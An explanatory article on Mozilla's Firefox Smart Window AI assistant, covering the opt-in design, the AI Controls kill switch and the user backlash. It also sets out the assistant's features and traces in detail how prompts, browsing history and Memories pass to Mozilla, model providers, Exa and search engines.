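# Firefox Smart Window and its Mistral models

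## What is Firefox Smart Window, and why did Mozilla make it optional?

Firefox Smart Window is an optional window type in the desktop version of Mozilla's Firefox browser. It works much like an ordinary browser window but has a built-in AI assistant that can draw on the user's open tabs and browsing history. Mozilla announced the feature in November 2025 as AI Window and still calls it a beta. Users can choose which AI model generates the assistant's answers, and since September 2026 the choices have included Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral.

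Mozilla describes Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox, as a "nonprofit-backed tech company". According to Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025), the company is trying to position itself as an independent, privacy-focused alternative to Big Tech in a market that Google's Chrome dominates. People who had chosen Firefox as such an alternative were among the loudest objectors when Mozilla turned to AI.

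### Browser, assistant and model

A Smart Window uses three pieces of software. The browser fetches and displays web pages. The assistant is the window's chat feature, which takes the user's question, gathers relevant page text or history, and shows the answer. The answer comes from a large language model ("model" for short), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and replies to whatever text it receives.

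For each reply, the assistant sends the model a prompt made up of the user's question and any added page text, history or Memories. The model works only from this prompt and its training, and has no access to the user's screen. Memories are short inferences about the user's interests, which Firefox draws from chats and browsing and stores on the user's device. If someone reading a recipe types "halve this", the prompt includes the recipe as well as the request.

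Mozilla builds the browser and the assistant, and offers a choice of models built by other companies. Users can switch models and keep the same assistant.

### The three windows and the older sidebar

Firefox on the desktop now has three kinds of window. A Classic Window is the ordinary kind, without the built-in assistant. A Private Window keeps no history of what the user does in it. A Smart Window adds the assistant and requires the user to sign in to a Mozilla account. According to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, a user can have any mix of the three open at once, and can turn a Classic Window into a Smart Window and back without losing its tabs. Since version 151.0.2, users can also make Smart Window their default, so that it opens whenever the browser starts, but only after enabling it and going through its introductory screens.

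Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, has compared Smart Window to the Private Window, calling it a "one-way door to AI" in remarks that appear in Thurrott's *Mozilla Evolves Smart Window in Firefox Ahead of General Release*. The comparison fits how users enter and leave Smart Window better than it fits how the feature handles data. Smart Window has no access to anything that happens in a Private Window, but it can draw on browsing in Classic Windows, even if someone opens a Smart Window for only one task. If the user allows Memories, Firefox can form them from browsing in both Classic and Smart Windows, and the assistant can search the history of both when the user asks about it.

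Firefox had chatbots before it had Smart Window. Mozilla previewed them in late 2024 and shipped them in Firefox 135 in February 2025, as Thurrott's *Mozilla Announces AI Window for Firefox* recounts. They sit in a panel at the side of the window, and each is an outside company's own service. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, a post of 2 September 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Le Chat, which is Mistral's chatbot. (Mistral was therefore already in Firefox, in a small way, before its model came to Smart Window.)

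Mozilla says the sidebar chatbots cannot see the user's open tabs or browsing history, so a user who wants one to compare two laptops has to supply the details. In a Smart Window, the user can type @, pick the two laptop tabs and ask. This access is the main reason Smart Window is more useful than the sidebar, but it also requires the user to trust it with more information.

### From AI Window to Smart Window

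Mozilla announced the new window in a blog post, *Introducing AI, the Firefox way*, which The Bridge Chronicle's *Mozilla Introduces Opt-In ‘AI Window’ in Firefox as Browser AI Race Intensifies* dates to 13 November 2025. The window was not yet available to download, and the post invited people to join a waitlist. It promised that the window would be entirely opt-in and that anyone who tried it could switch it off.

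Mozilla said it made Smart Window optional because some of its users use AI every day, some use it now and then, and many are curious but unsure where to begin. It argued that browsers from AI companies make people choose between using AI all the time and not using it at all, and that Firefox could do better by leaving the decision to users. Mozilla said it was building the feature because AI was becoming a common way to reach the web, and an independent browser ought to influence how that happens.

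Mozilla could have made the assistant optional with a button in the ordinary window, but a separate window makes the choice easier to see. In the test version that OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried, the browser's whole colour scheme changed when the user entered Smart Window, so users could tell at a glance whether the assistant was there.

The first code arrived over the winter in Nightly, the daily test version of Firefox. Mozilla's developers added a setting, browser.aiwindow.enabled, that let testers open an AI Window, and warned that these were "extremely early days". Later work added Memories and the @ shortcut for tabs, and changed "aiwindow" to "smartwindow" in the names of the settings. Mozilla's development notes give no reason for the change of name. In the build covered in Windows Report's *Early first look*, the input box had three buttons, Ask, Search and Go, but only Search worked.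 By March 2026, OMG! Ubuntu had got the assistant to answer questions about web pages in a beta of Firefox 149 on a Mac, but not on Linux.

### The argument over AI in Firefox

Users complained from the start, and a day after the announcement eWeek published *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback* (2025). The larger dispute began on 16 December 2025, when Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, until then general manager of Firefox, became chief executive of Mozilla Corporation and set out a strategy on Mozilla's blog. He wrote that AI "should always be a choice", something people can easily turn off. He also announced that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser", and that over the next three years Mozilla would invest in AI and find revenue beyond search.

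People focused on the phrase "AI browser." Tangermann collected some of the reactions in *After Outcry, Firefox Promises “Kill Switch” That Turns Off All AI Features*, including one from a user who had come back to Firefox because it was the last browser without AI. An open letter on Reddit's Firefox forum complained that a post about agency and choice said little about what users had asked for, and that Mozilla was neglecting basic features. The owner of the site GamingOnLinux objected that even with an off switch, Mozilla would still be pouring resources into AI.

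Mozilla staff replied within days. GamingOnLinux's *Firefox dev clarifies there will be an AI 'kill switch'* (2025) quotes Firefox developer Jake Archibald as saying that Firefox would get an option to disable every AI feature, which staff had been calling the "AI kill switch" internally. Enzor-DeMeo promised on Reddit that the switch would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. The replies calmed some people and annoyed others. One user answered that if people need a switch to turn AI off, the features are opt-out and Mozilla should stop calling them opt-in.

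Archibald had anticipated this and conceded that "opt-in" has grey areas, such as whether a new toolbar button counts if nothing happens until someone clicks it. Mozilla considers a feature opt-in if it does not run until the user agrees to it. Many objectors used the term to mean that they should not see the feature, or an invitation to try it, unless they went looking for it. Some wanted it offered only as an extension, not included in the browser. Smart Window meets Mozilla's definition because users must sign in and set it up before it does anything, but it fails the strictest definition because it ships as part of Firefox.

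The most detailed objection came from Alex Kontos, who maintains Waterfox, a rival browser built on Firefox's code. Kontos has an obvious interest in attracting disappointed Firefox users, and is open about what Waterfox offers them. In *No AI* Here*, Kontos (2025) argues that a browser is a "user agent" that carries out its user's instructions on the web. A language model placed between the user and the browser becomes a second agent, which interprets pages and requests by a logic that nobody can inspect. An off switch does not address this worry, because people who leave the model on would still have to keep watch over a system they can't audit.

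Kontos narrowed the claim a day later. Translation software is a neural network too, but it does a single job and a user can compare the translation with the original. Kontos distrusts a general-purpose model with broad access to someone's browsing. That describes Smart Window better than anything else in Firefox, so the objection applies. But Kontos also pictured an AI that reorganises tabs and rewrites history, which overstates what the assistant can do. It can group or close tabs when the user asks, but Mozilla describes nothing that would let it alter the user's history, and says that it cannot act independently.

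A former Mozilla employee made a different complaint on hidde.blog. They thought the features seemed mostly sensible and welcomed the off switch, but argued that turning AI off in one's own browser doesn't prevent the harm it may do to other people, such as students who stop reading anything long, or readers whom biased summaries push towards extremism. They asked Mozilla for better defaults, plainer warnings about risk and less excitement.

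### What AI Controls block

Mozilla announced the switch in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* on 2 February 2026 and released it with Firefox 148 on 24 February. Officially called AI Controls, it is a page in the desktop browser's settings. At launch it covered five features: page translation, automatic descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, previews that list a linked page's key points, and the sidebar chatbots. Mozilla has since added Smart Window.

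At the top of the page is a single toggle, "Block AI enhancements". Turning it on blocks the existing generative AI features and any that Mozilla adds later, and stops the pop-ups that promote them. Mozilla says the choice survives updates. Below the toggle, each feature has a menu of its own, and Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines the settings as follows:

- Available: the user sees the feature and can use it.
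- Enabled: the user has opted in to it.
- Blocked: the user neither sees the feature nor can use it, and Firefox deletes any model it had already downloaded to the computer for that feature.

Someone can block everything with the main toggle, then use the menus to bring back translation alone, and future features will still arrive blocked. Choosing Blocked for Smart Window removes the options to open it from the browser's menus. Anyone who has already turned on the main toggle does not need to do anything more.

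The switch has limits, and Mozilla states most of them. It does not affect what Mozilla calls traditional machine learning, which classifies, ranks or personalises. It stops browser extensions from using the AI that Firefox supplies, but they can still call outside AI services. It also does not affect AI that belongs to a website or search engine. The people who asked for an extension wanted the code for AI features out of the browser, and Mozilla does not claim that blocking a feature removes its code.

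Accounts of the default setting differ. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) reported that Firefox blocks AI features until the user opts in. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a feedback thread opened by a Mozilla product manager, a user named stef described the default as Available, meaning that Firefox offers a feature at a relevant moment, asks permission, and only then downloads the model. Stef's account fits Mozilla's instructions better, since Mozilla tells people who want no AI to turn on the toggle that blocks it. If someone never opens the settings page, Firefox will not run these features unasked, but it may well offer them.

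### Did the switch satisfy anyone?

Having a choice satisfied some sceptics. On the Linux news site LWN, josh (2026), in *Appreciating the nuance in configuration*, disliked the addition of more AI to Firefox but liked being able to block everything and then allow one feature. In Mozilla's thread, a user who dislikes AI defended the design at length against others who dislike it, and asked only that Firefox show new users the choice when they first start the browser.

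Making Smart Window optional did not satisfy others in the thread. A retired engineer who had used Firefox since its beginnings was leaving because Mozilla had taken up AI at all, whatever the settings page offered. Another participant, who works in security, argued that new AI code gives attackers a new way in, and that Mozilla should have kept it in an extension. Fast Company Middle East predicted such reactions in its coverage of Smart Window, naming two groups that an opt-in would not win over: people who oppose generative AI outright, and people who want Mozilla to spend its money only on the core browser. That seems right, since a switch helps people who don't want to see the feature but doesn't address objections to Mozilla's priorities or to what AI does to people who use other software.

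Eight months later, Enzor-DeMeo returned to the episode in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026). The chief executive calls the backlash deserved and describes building the switch as one of the first decisions in the job, which Mozilla then hurried along. Archibald's posts suggest that the idea already had a nickname inside the company by then, so the outcry probably sped it up more than it created it. Mozilla had promised an opt-in window even earlier, in November. In the months after launch, only about 1% of users turned AI off completely, and 3% turned off particular features.

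Enzor-DeMeo does not take the numbers as evidence that people like AI, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The essay concludes that people value being able to opt out even if they never do. That may be true, but the figures can't show it, nor can they show that the critics were a tiny minority. They leave out everyone who had already moved to Waterfox or another browser. They also provide little information about people who never look at the settings, for whom the default matters far more than the switch. Enzor-DeMeo's own Reddit reply in December had listed "people who never change a default setting" among the users Firefox must serve.

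When OMG! Ubuntu turned on Smart Window in the March beta, the list of Memories already included searches and site visits from months before the tester opted in. Mozilla called this a mistake and said it would limit Memories to activity after the user opts in. Its help page from September 2026 says that Memories can come from chats and from "anything stored in your browser history", including history from Classic Windows, and gives no starting date.

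## What can the assistant do, and what can it not do?

The Smart Window assistant answers questions about web pages, finds pages the user visited earlier and tidies open tabs. Since late October 2026, it can also suggest text for online forms and check chosen pages for changes, but these features launched only in the United States and Canada. It does not submit forms, buy things or make bookings.

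Users can chat with the assistant from a new tab, or click the Ask button to open it in a sidebar next to the current page. Firefox saves chats automatically so users can return to them.

### Reading, comparing and finding pages

The simplest requests concern the page on screen, which the assistant automatically takes into account when the assistant is open in the sidebar. Mozilla suggests asking it to "Summarize this page in two sentences", list every person the page mentions, or write a five-question quiz on the page. Since July 2026, according to Mozilla's *152.0.6 Firefox Release* (2026), users can also select part of a page and ask for a summary or an explanation of that part alone. For example, someone reading a rental contract could ask the assistant to explain one confusing clause.

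A reader can check a summary against the page, but some answers need knowledge that the page doesn't contain. Mozilla also suggests asking for a gluten-free version of a recipe. The page lists the original ingredients, but the substitutes come from the model's training or from a web search, which the assistant runs by itself when it needs more information.

A user can ask about several pages at once by typing @ or clicking a plus button, then picking from a list of recent tabs. Mozilla's example is "Compare @Tab and @Tab", followed by the buyer's criteria. Mozilla also suggests "Compare the headphones I have open", which doesn't name any tabs. This would require the assistant to find the right tabs itself, but elsewhere on the same help page Mozilla lists only the current page and the tabs a user picks as sources for the assistant.

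The assistant can search the user's browsing history. A typical request is "List all links to Denver hotels I looked at last week." According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, the assistant first searches the titles and addresses of pages in the history, then opens the likely matches in the background and adds the relevant parts to the prompt. Because it reopens the page, it may find a different price from the one the user saw last week. In August 2026 Mozilla added page thumbnails to the results, which help users distinguish pages with similar titles.

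### Tidying tabs and returning to a task

If a user types "Group my tabs about travel", the assistant will group those tabs and name the group, unless the user supplies a name. The user can also type "Close my tabs about travel" to close them. Mozilla announced in *Smart Window*, a post of 18 August 2026, that the feature could also suggest groups and spot duplicate tabs, which the user can close with a click.

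Closing tabs by topic needs more care than grouping them, because the assistant decides which tabs belong to the topic. It might classify a page of visa rules as travel or as paperwork. Mozilla's instructions don't mention a step where the user confirms the list before the tabs close.

Firefox 155, released on 1 September, added suggested prompts for resuming an earlier topic, which Mozilla's *155.0 Firefox Release* (2026) calls "resume conversation starters". The user can choose one instead of writing a request. SiliconANGLE's *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant* (2026) describes someone who might want this, a shopper who has a dozen tabs of computer parts open, goes to lunch, and comes back unable to remember which shop had the best price.

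Mozilla releases many of these functions gradually, so two people with the same version of Firefox may not have the same ones.

### A purchase, from the first tab to the answer

Suppose someone wants headphones for a noisy train journey and can spend $200. They open two product pages from different shops in a Smart Window.

A buyer comparing two pairs of headphones clicks Ask on the first product page. The assistant already has that page, so the buyer types @ to add the other one. Mozilla's sample request leaves a blank for criteria such as price, ratings or quality, which the buyer has to fill in. They could ask, "Which of these would you recommend for a noisy train, under $200, if battery life matters more to me than sound quality?" Without the last clause, the answer would rest on a guess about what matters to them. If they have turned on Memories, these may also influence the answer,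 so someone with a recorded interest in running might get a recommendation for the lighter pair.

The model then writes a comparison, and the buyer has some checking to do:

- **The facts on the page.** Prices and battery life in the answer should match the two product pages, which are still open beside the chat.
- **The full cost.** Some shops reveal the delivery charge only at checkout. The assistant can't complete a purchase, so the buyer has to find the total.
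- **Facts from elsewhere.** If neither page covers noise cancellation, the assistant may search the web and list its sources. The buyer should open them, since a review may concern last year's version of the same headphones.
- **Personal assumptions.** The chat shows which Memories went into the prompt, and the buyer can run the question again without them.

Even an accurate comparison of two product pages relies on what the shops chose to write about their own goods. The buyer could ask the assistant to find a review they read last week, check that it is the right one, and then ask whether it changes the recommendation.

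The buyer places the order themselves. If both pairs cost too much, the buyer can ask Smart Window to watch the pages for a price cut. When the search is over, they can tell it to close the tabs about headphones.

Mozilla's product page, *Built for getting stuff done*, quotes people who have used Smart Window in much this way. One liked having the chat explain the differences between products while the web page showed the products themselves. Another used it to go through a seller's record and buyer reviews faster than they could have alone. Mozilla selected these comments and doesn't name the people who made them, so they are better evidence of what users try than of how often it works.

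### Form filling and page alerts

In September 2026, Mozilla still listed "Fill out forms" among the things the assistant could not do. The company's public roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, was last updated on 7 October and has a "Try now" link beside both form filling and page alerts. Both links lead to the general page for turning on Smart Window, so they don't show whether either feature was working on that date.

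The launch came later that month. Mendes (2026), in *Firefox's Smart Window gets form autofill and website monitoring*, reported that Mozilla announced both functions on 27 October. Agarwal (2026), in *Firefox can now fill out boring forms and monitor websites for you*, also describes them as available. The next day, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, drawing on Mozilla's announcement, reported in *A Firefox már űrlapokat tölt ki és weboldalakat figyel helyettünk* that both functions were in beta on the desktop, in English, for users in the United States and Canada, and that Mozilla planned to bring them to other regions over the following months.

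The form filler is meant for people who repeatedly enter similar details, such as job applicants. When a form has at least four text fields, Firefox offers a "Fill from sources" option. The user chooses which open tabs to draw on, such as a professional profile and a portfolio, and the assistant proposes an entry for each field. The user can edit the proposals and must submit the form themselves. At launch, the assistant handled only text fields, so users still had to complete drop-down lists and PDF forms.

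Firefox could already fill in forms by copying saved names and addresses into matching fields, and those saved details stay on the computer. The new function has a model compose the text, and it can draft answers to employers' questions about past behaviour. Such a draft needs closer checking than a summary does, because if the model exaggerates someone's role in a project, the claim goes to an employer under the applicant's name. Under Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026), people share the assistant's output at their own risk.

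PCWPlus also reports that form filling runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so someone who chooses Mistral's model for chat would apparently still use a Google model for forms.

To set up a page alert, the user types "/watch" in the chat, describes the change to watch for and picks up to five web pages. Firefox then checks the pages daily or weekly. It shows the results under a button marked Tasks, and sends desktop notifications if the user turns them on. A user can run 15 of these tasks at once. If nothing changes for 60 days the task pauses, and after 90 days it stops permanently.

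The checks happen only while Firefox is open. The alerts should catch a new job advertisement that stays up for a fortnight, but they could easily miss a one-day sale, particularly if the checks are weekly or the laptop stays closed all day.

A third roadmap item, "Pick Up Where You Left Off", also has a "Try now" link. It is meant to bring back related tabs and recently visited pages together. The conversation starters in Firefox 155 do part of this, but that version's release notes don't describe the full feature. Mozilla's *161.0.1 Firefox Release* (2026), dated 2 December, lists only bug fixes and doesn't mention Smart Window.

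### How far does the assistant act for the user?

Mozilla's documents are inconsistent about whether the assistant can act for users. On the September help page, Mozilla wrote that the assistant "can't take actions on your behalf". In the privacy notice, it wrote that the assistant can perform certain actions when asked, such as closing and organising tabs. The two statements are compatible if the help page is mainly about actions on websites, as most of its examples are: clicking buttons, completing purchases, booking flights and signing in with saved passwords.

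Mozilla also wrote on the help page that the assistant cannot "act independently in any way". That was a strong claim even in September, when the assistant already decided whether to search the web. Page alerts make it harder to defend, since Firefox can keep checking a page for weeks after a single request. However, Firefox only checks the page and reports back, and the user decides what to do next.

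The position since the October launch is as follows:

| Task | Can the assistant do it? | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for missing information | Yes, automatically | Asks the original question |
| Open previously visited pages in the background | Yes | Asks about their history |
| Group or close tabs | Yes | Asks, or accepts a suggestion |
| Fill in text fields on a form | Yes, in the US and Canada at launch | Chooses the source tabs, checks the text and submits the form |
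| Check pages for changes | Yes, in the US and Canada at launch | Sets up the task and keeps Firefox open |
| Buy, book, sign in to sites or change browser settings | No | Does it personally |

The last row comes from the September help page, and reports of the October launch don't contradict it. Leaving the final click to the user is slightly less convenient, but it limits the harm if a malicious page misleads the model.

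### Who can use it, and how much?

Smart Window users need a desktop computer and a Mozilla account, and they must be at least 18, which they confirm by accepting the terms of use. Mozilla can withdraw the feature at any time under those terms, so depending on it is risky.

Mozilla limits how much a user can chat with the assistant each day. Its help page doesn't say how many messages are allowed, so users learn they've reached the limit when a notice appears. They can still browse in the Smart Window, but the assistant won't answer until the count resets at midnight Eastern Time, which is usually 6 a.m. in France.

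Some functions use small models that run on the user's computer. Mozilla asks for at least 4 GB of available memory for these, meaning memory that other programs aren't using, so a machine sold with 4 GB probably won't have enough. Smart Window still opens on such a machine, but the assistant won't use Memories to personalise its answers and may be worse at searching history.

Firefox can't sync chats or Memories between devices, so a chat started on a work computer can't be continued on a laptop at home. The assistant also can't access passwords, payment details, unread emails or files on the computer.

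Smart Window has a few minor limits on customisation. It has one light and one dark theme and ignores any others the user has installed. Its new-tab page has a single box for questions and web addresses, and users can change little about the page. Mozilla says it expects to loosen both restrictions.

### What reviewers found

The fullest hands-on account is It's FOSS's *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little*. Its author, Sourav Rudra, used Firefox 151.0.2 on the Linux system Ubuntu 26.04, with a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried several tasks:

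- Rudra asked for advice about an imaginary situation in life. The reply took some time to arrive but was "on point", and the follow-up questions it suggested were relevant.
- Rudra asked for a summary of an article about the 3D-printer maker Bambu Lab and a software licence. The summary was detailed, and Rudra noticed no major problems.
- Rudra searched for food to go with shawarma, then asked the assistant whether the suggestions in the search results came from authentic culinary traditions. Rudra was surprised that it engaged with the question properly.

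The summary is the most informative of these because Rudra wrote the article and was well placed to notice a mistake. The other two show that the assistant can hold a sensible conversation, but Rudra doesn't report checking its answers. Overall, Rudra, who prefers to keep AI out of Firefox on most days, found it useful without being pushy and thought it was shaping up well for a beta.

Rudra got the assistant working on Linux, where OMG! Ubuntu had failed in March, but this test is also out of date. It took place before the August additions for web answers and tabs, the form filler, and Mistral Small 4 were added. The good summary in Rudra's test came from Alibaba's model, so it isn't evidence about Mistral's.

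Nobody appears to have published measurements of the assistant's accuracy. In the notes for Firefox 155, Mozilla promised "accurate, trustworthy" answers from the web in about a fifth of the previous time, but gave a figure only for speed. In its terms of use, Mozilla warns that answers may be inaccurate or invented, and tells users not to rely on them as their only source of facts or in place of professional advice.

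A proper test would have to assess how well the assistant finds and reads pages, as well as how well it writes. It can find the wrong page in someone's browsing history and summarise it faultlessly, or find the right page and misread the price. Testers would need to count these errors separately for each model on offer to estimate how often shoppers who trust the answers choose the wrong product.

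## What happens to a question typed into Smart Window?

Most questions typed into Smart Window leave the user's computer. Firefox does some work on the device, including sorting the request and searching the browsing history. It then sends a prompt to a Mozilla server, which passes it to the company that runs the model. Mozilla says that neither it nor that company keeps the prompt. Firefox saves the chat on the user's computer.

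### A question about yesterday's recipe

Mozilla's privacy notice for Smart Window includes a sample question: "what were the ingredients of that chicken pasta recipe I saw yesterday?" To answer it, Firefox has to find the page, read it and get a model to write a reply.

A small model on the user's computer first predicts whether the user wants to open a web address, run an ordinary web search or start a chat. Mozilla staff described these three options in laustin's *Smart Window Beta Feedback*, a forum thread for testers. The user can override the prediction from a menu in the input box.

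The pasta question should count as a chat, but a different wording might make it a search. In Mozilla's tests of the classifier, the correct label for "Can you FIND me the docs for PageAssist?" is search, so "find me that pasta recipe" might be labeled the same way. It would then go to the user's search engine, which is the wrong place to look for a page in the user's own history. One tester in the feedback thread found that every prompt became a Google search unless they chose Ask by hand, and called this close to a worst case for someone who cares about privacy.

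If the chat is about past browsing, Firefox next searches the user's history. In Mozilla's code, the search uses an index that compares meanings as well as words, so a search for pasta could find a page called "Creamy penne with roast chicken" even though "pasta" isn't in the title. Firefox then reopens the likely matches, so the recipe site gets another visit from the user's computer. To keep a page out of these searches, the user has to delete it from their history or bookmarks.

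Another tester inspected the requests and found that the assistant received only about 10,000 characters of each page. Recipe blogs often open with a long story, so the ingredients could fall outside the limit.

The privacy notice describes all this as happening before Firefox sends the finished prompt, but the code suggests that the question reaches the model first. Mozilla defines history search and page reading as "tools", functions that the model can call and Firefox then runs. The model would call the history search, process the results and then call the page reader. If so, the model provider probably receives the titles and addresses of some other pages that the search found, as well as the recipe itself.

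Firefox also looks for relevant Memories and adds them to the prompt, so the prompt may include both the chicken recipe and a note that the user prefers vegan food. If a question seems to concern a place, the assistant may add the user's approximate location. According to the notes in Mozilla's code, Firefox gets this location from a service that estimates it from the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Firefox reduces the result to a city, region and country and doesn't save it in the browser's settings.

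The request goes to Mozilla with a token showing that the user has signed in. In Mozilla's code, the token's permissions include the account's user ID, so the server can link a request to an account. Mozilla needs a link like this to enforce the daily limit on chats. According to a copy of the setup notes for Mozilla's server software, the software authenticates requests and manages a budget for each user.

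Mozilla then forwards the prompt from its own IP address. The model provider receives neither the user's IP address nor an identifier for their browser or computer, according to Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*. (A custom model bypasses Mozilla's server, so its operator receives the request directly.)

The reply returns by the same route. When the user asks a follow-up question, Firefox sends the earlier part of the conversation again because, according to staff in the feedback thread, the chat isn't stored once the model has replied. Firefox removes repeated copies of the same page from the prompt, but a sensitive page can stay in the prompt until the user starts a new chat.

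Firefox sends the model some requests without the user typing a question. It suggests questions to ask, and a tester running a model on their own machine complained that the model had to generate new suggestions every time they moved to another page. With one of Mozilla's hosted models, those requests would presumably pass through Mozilla's server too.

### When the assistant searches the web

If the user asks whether the pasta sauce freezes well and the recipe doesn't cover it, the assistant may search the web through Exa, which runs a search index for AI systems. Mozilla lists three kinds of question that might prompt a search: those about recent events, those that depend on a specific fact, and those that the user's pages, history and Memories don't cover.

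Earlier versions used Google. When OMG! Ubuntu tried the beta in March 2026, most specific questions opened a Google results page in the tab. The assistant then moved to the sidebar and answered from the top results, including any Google AI overview. It could also write and run follow-up searches. Google received these queries much as it would if the user had typed them.

From 4 August 2026, the assistant could answer directly from Exa's results instead of sending the user to a search engine, according to Mozilla's *153.0.3 Firefox Release* (2026). Mozilla released this gradually, and Exa (2026) announced the partnership on 17 August. Firefox 155 followed on 1 September with faster answers and citations.

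Exa receives much less than the model provider does. Mozilla's code for web search sends Exa only a query, which the assistant may have reworded. The assistant can also add some context from the chat, but that goes to the model that writes the answer. Exa returns a list of pages with titles, addresses and short excerpts. Mozilla says it calls Exa on the user's behalf and that the request contains no personal identifiers linking the query to the user.

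That promise covers what Mozilla attaches to the query, but the words of the query can still help identify the person who typed it. Anyone could ask "Can you freeze cream sauce?", but a question about a planning dispute on a short street could come from only a few households.

A model then reads the excerpts and can request the full text of up to three pages. Firefox fetches these directly, waiting up to 15 seconds for each by default, so the websites receive requests from the user's computer, although Exa does not. Mozilla has fixed ("pinned") the model for this step in advance. Someone who has picked Mistral's model for chat may therefore have a different company's model reading the question and drafting the web answer.

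If that model's output is malformed or indicates that it can't answer, the assistant can fall back on an ordinary web search. The privacy notice allows the assistant to tailor this search using Memories, browsing context or the chat. The search engine handles the query under its own privacy policy and has not agreed to Mozilla's retention rules, so this is the least protected route a question can take. For example, a user who asks for dinner ideas could send Google a search for vegan dinners because the assistant added "vegan" from a Memory.

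### How Firefox makes Memories

Firefox sends data to make Memories even when the user hasn't typed a question. When It's FOSS set up Smart Window, the boxes for using chats and browsing as sources were already ticked, so a user who clicked straight through would have agreed to both.

According to Mozilla's help page *Memories in Smart Window*, the first batch may use up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit comes first. This seems to conflict with Mozilla's promise, made after OMG! Ubuntu's test in March, to use only activity from after the user opts in. An early 2026 version of Mozilla's code already had the same limits, so the page seems to describe the behaviour that Mozilla had promised to change. Mozilla may have changed the feature without correcting the page, but it is safer for a new user to assume that Firefox will look back about two months.

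Mozilla's server does the processing. In the early 2026 code, Firefox condensed the history to at most 100 website domains, 60 page titles and 10 searches for a first batch. Mozilla's current code instead sorts page visits, searches and chat messages by time and groups them into sessions. It drops sessions that plainly contain nothing useful and sends the rest to a language model, which proposes Memories. It then sends another request to a model to remove any Memories that are too generic, too short-lived or too sensitive.

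Mozilla says it has filters to help prevent Memories about health, finance and legal matters. These filters work on Memories that the model has already drafted from a person's browsing. If someone reads about lupus, a filter can stop Firefox from saving "Researches treatments for lupus", but the titles of the pages may have gone to the server by then. Firefox also has a detector for details such as identity numbers, bank cards and home addresses, which wouldn't necessarily catch the title of a medical article.

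After the first batch, Firefox updates Memories in the background. Visiting 30 new pages or sending 10 new messages can trigger an update, and fewer visits can trigger one if the user's interests have noticeably changed. Updates pause while Smart Window is closed, but when the user returns to it, Firefox can use the browsing they did in the meantime.

The finished Memories return to the device and expire after a limited period unless the user's later activity suggests that they are still relevant, though Mozilla doesn't state the period in its privacy notice. Users can view and delete them in the settings, but several of the controls do less than their names suggest:

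- **Turning off learning** from browsing and chats stops new Memories. The assistant goes on using the old ones.
- **Turning off Memories for one chat** keeps them out of that chat's prompts. Firefox may still make new Memories from what the user types there.
- **Retry without memories** produces a fresh answer, but the first prompt has already gone to the model provider with the Memories in it.
- **Deleting history and chats** leaves the Memories in place.

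To remove Memories completely, a user has to turn off both sources and then choose "Delete all". This may become simpler, because the current code records which page visits and chats each batch of Memories came from, so that Firefox can respond when the user deletes a visit or chat. However, the help page still says that such deletions don't affect Memories.

### Who receives the data, and who keeps it?

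The table covers Mozilla's hosted models. Apart from what is on the user's own device, the last column rests on the companies' word.

| Who | What they receive | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | Everything: history, open pages, chats and Memories | Chats until the user deletes them; Memories until they expire or the user deletes them |
| Mozilla | The full prompt, the account token and the user's IP address; also browsing and chat data for making Memories | No chats or browsing data after processing, unless the user agrees to share them; some record of usage for the daily limit |
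| The model provider | The full prompt, from Mozilla's IP address | No prompts or replies, according to Mozilla |
| Exa | The search query, without personal identifiers | No query data, according to Exa |
| The user's search engine, if the assistant falls back on it | The query, possibly reworded using Memories or the chat | Whatever its own policy allows |

Zero data retention is the industry's term for a provider's promise not to keep prompts or replies after answering. Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* uses the term to describe the company's approach to AI, and Exa confirms that it retains none of Firefox's query data. Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* describes the policy for models in plainer words, saying that providers may briefly process a conversation to generate a response but do not save it. The same rules apply to every model on offer, and Mozilla says that nobody trains the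 models on Smart Window data.

These promises cover the text of chats, but Mozilla can still collect information about the chats. Mozilla's code sends a sample of chats to a model a second time for grading, and the model labels each chat by category and by whether it succeeded. Firefox then reports those labels to Mozilla with an ID for the chat, the name of the model and the number of turns. Firefox accepts only labels from a fixed list and replaces anything else with "unknown", which should stop the grading model from copying private text into the report.

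Firefox can grade a chat while it is happening and again later, from the copy on the device. Mozilla's scheduler runs the later round at most once every 24 hours. Mozilla sets the sampling rate remotely, so the code alone doesn't show how many chats Firefox grades, or whether Mozilla has turned the system on at all. These files also don't show whether another part of Firefox checks the user's data-sharing settings first.

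The grading can be compatible with Mozilla's promise not to retain chats, since Mozilla would receive only the labels. But a model may process a conversation a second time for Mozilla's benefit, after the user has had their answer. The privacy notice covers this only in general terms, as using data to improve features and performance. A user who reads "No data collection by default" on the safety page probably wouldn't expect it.

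If someone rates an answer with a thumbs up or down and submits the feedback form, Firefox sends their comments along with details such as the model and the length of the chat. Mozilla says its staff review chat logs only if the user agrees to share them.

### How private and how local is it?

Mozilla advertises Smart Window with the phrases "Your chats stay private" and ["privacy-first AI"]. These phrases are fair if "private" means that Mozilla hides the user's IP address, doesn't sell the data and limits what its partners may do with it, but misleading if a reader takes them to mean that nobody else receives the chat.

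The conversation does go to the model providers, and Mozilla's staff say that Firefox sends the earlier messages again with each new question. Mozilla's help pages can give the wrong impression, because Mozilla answers "No" to the question "Does my conversation history go to the model providers?" and then explains that the providers don't store it.

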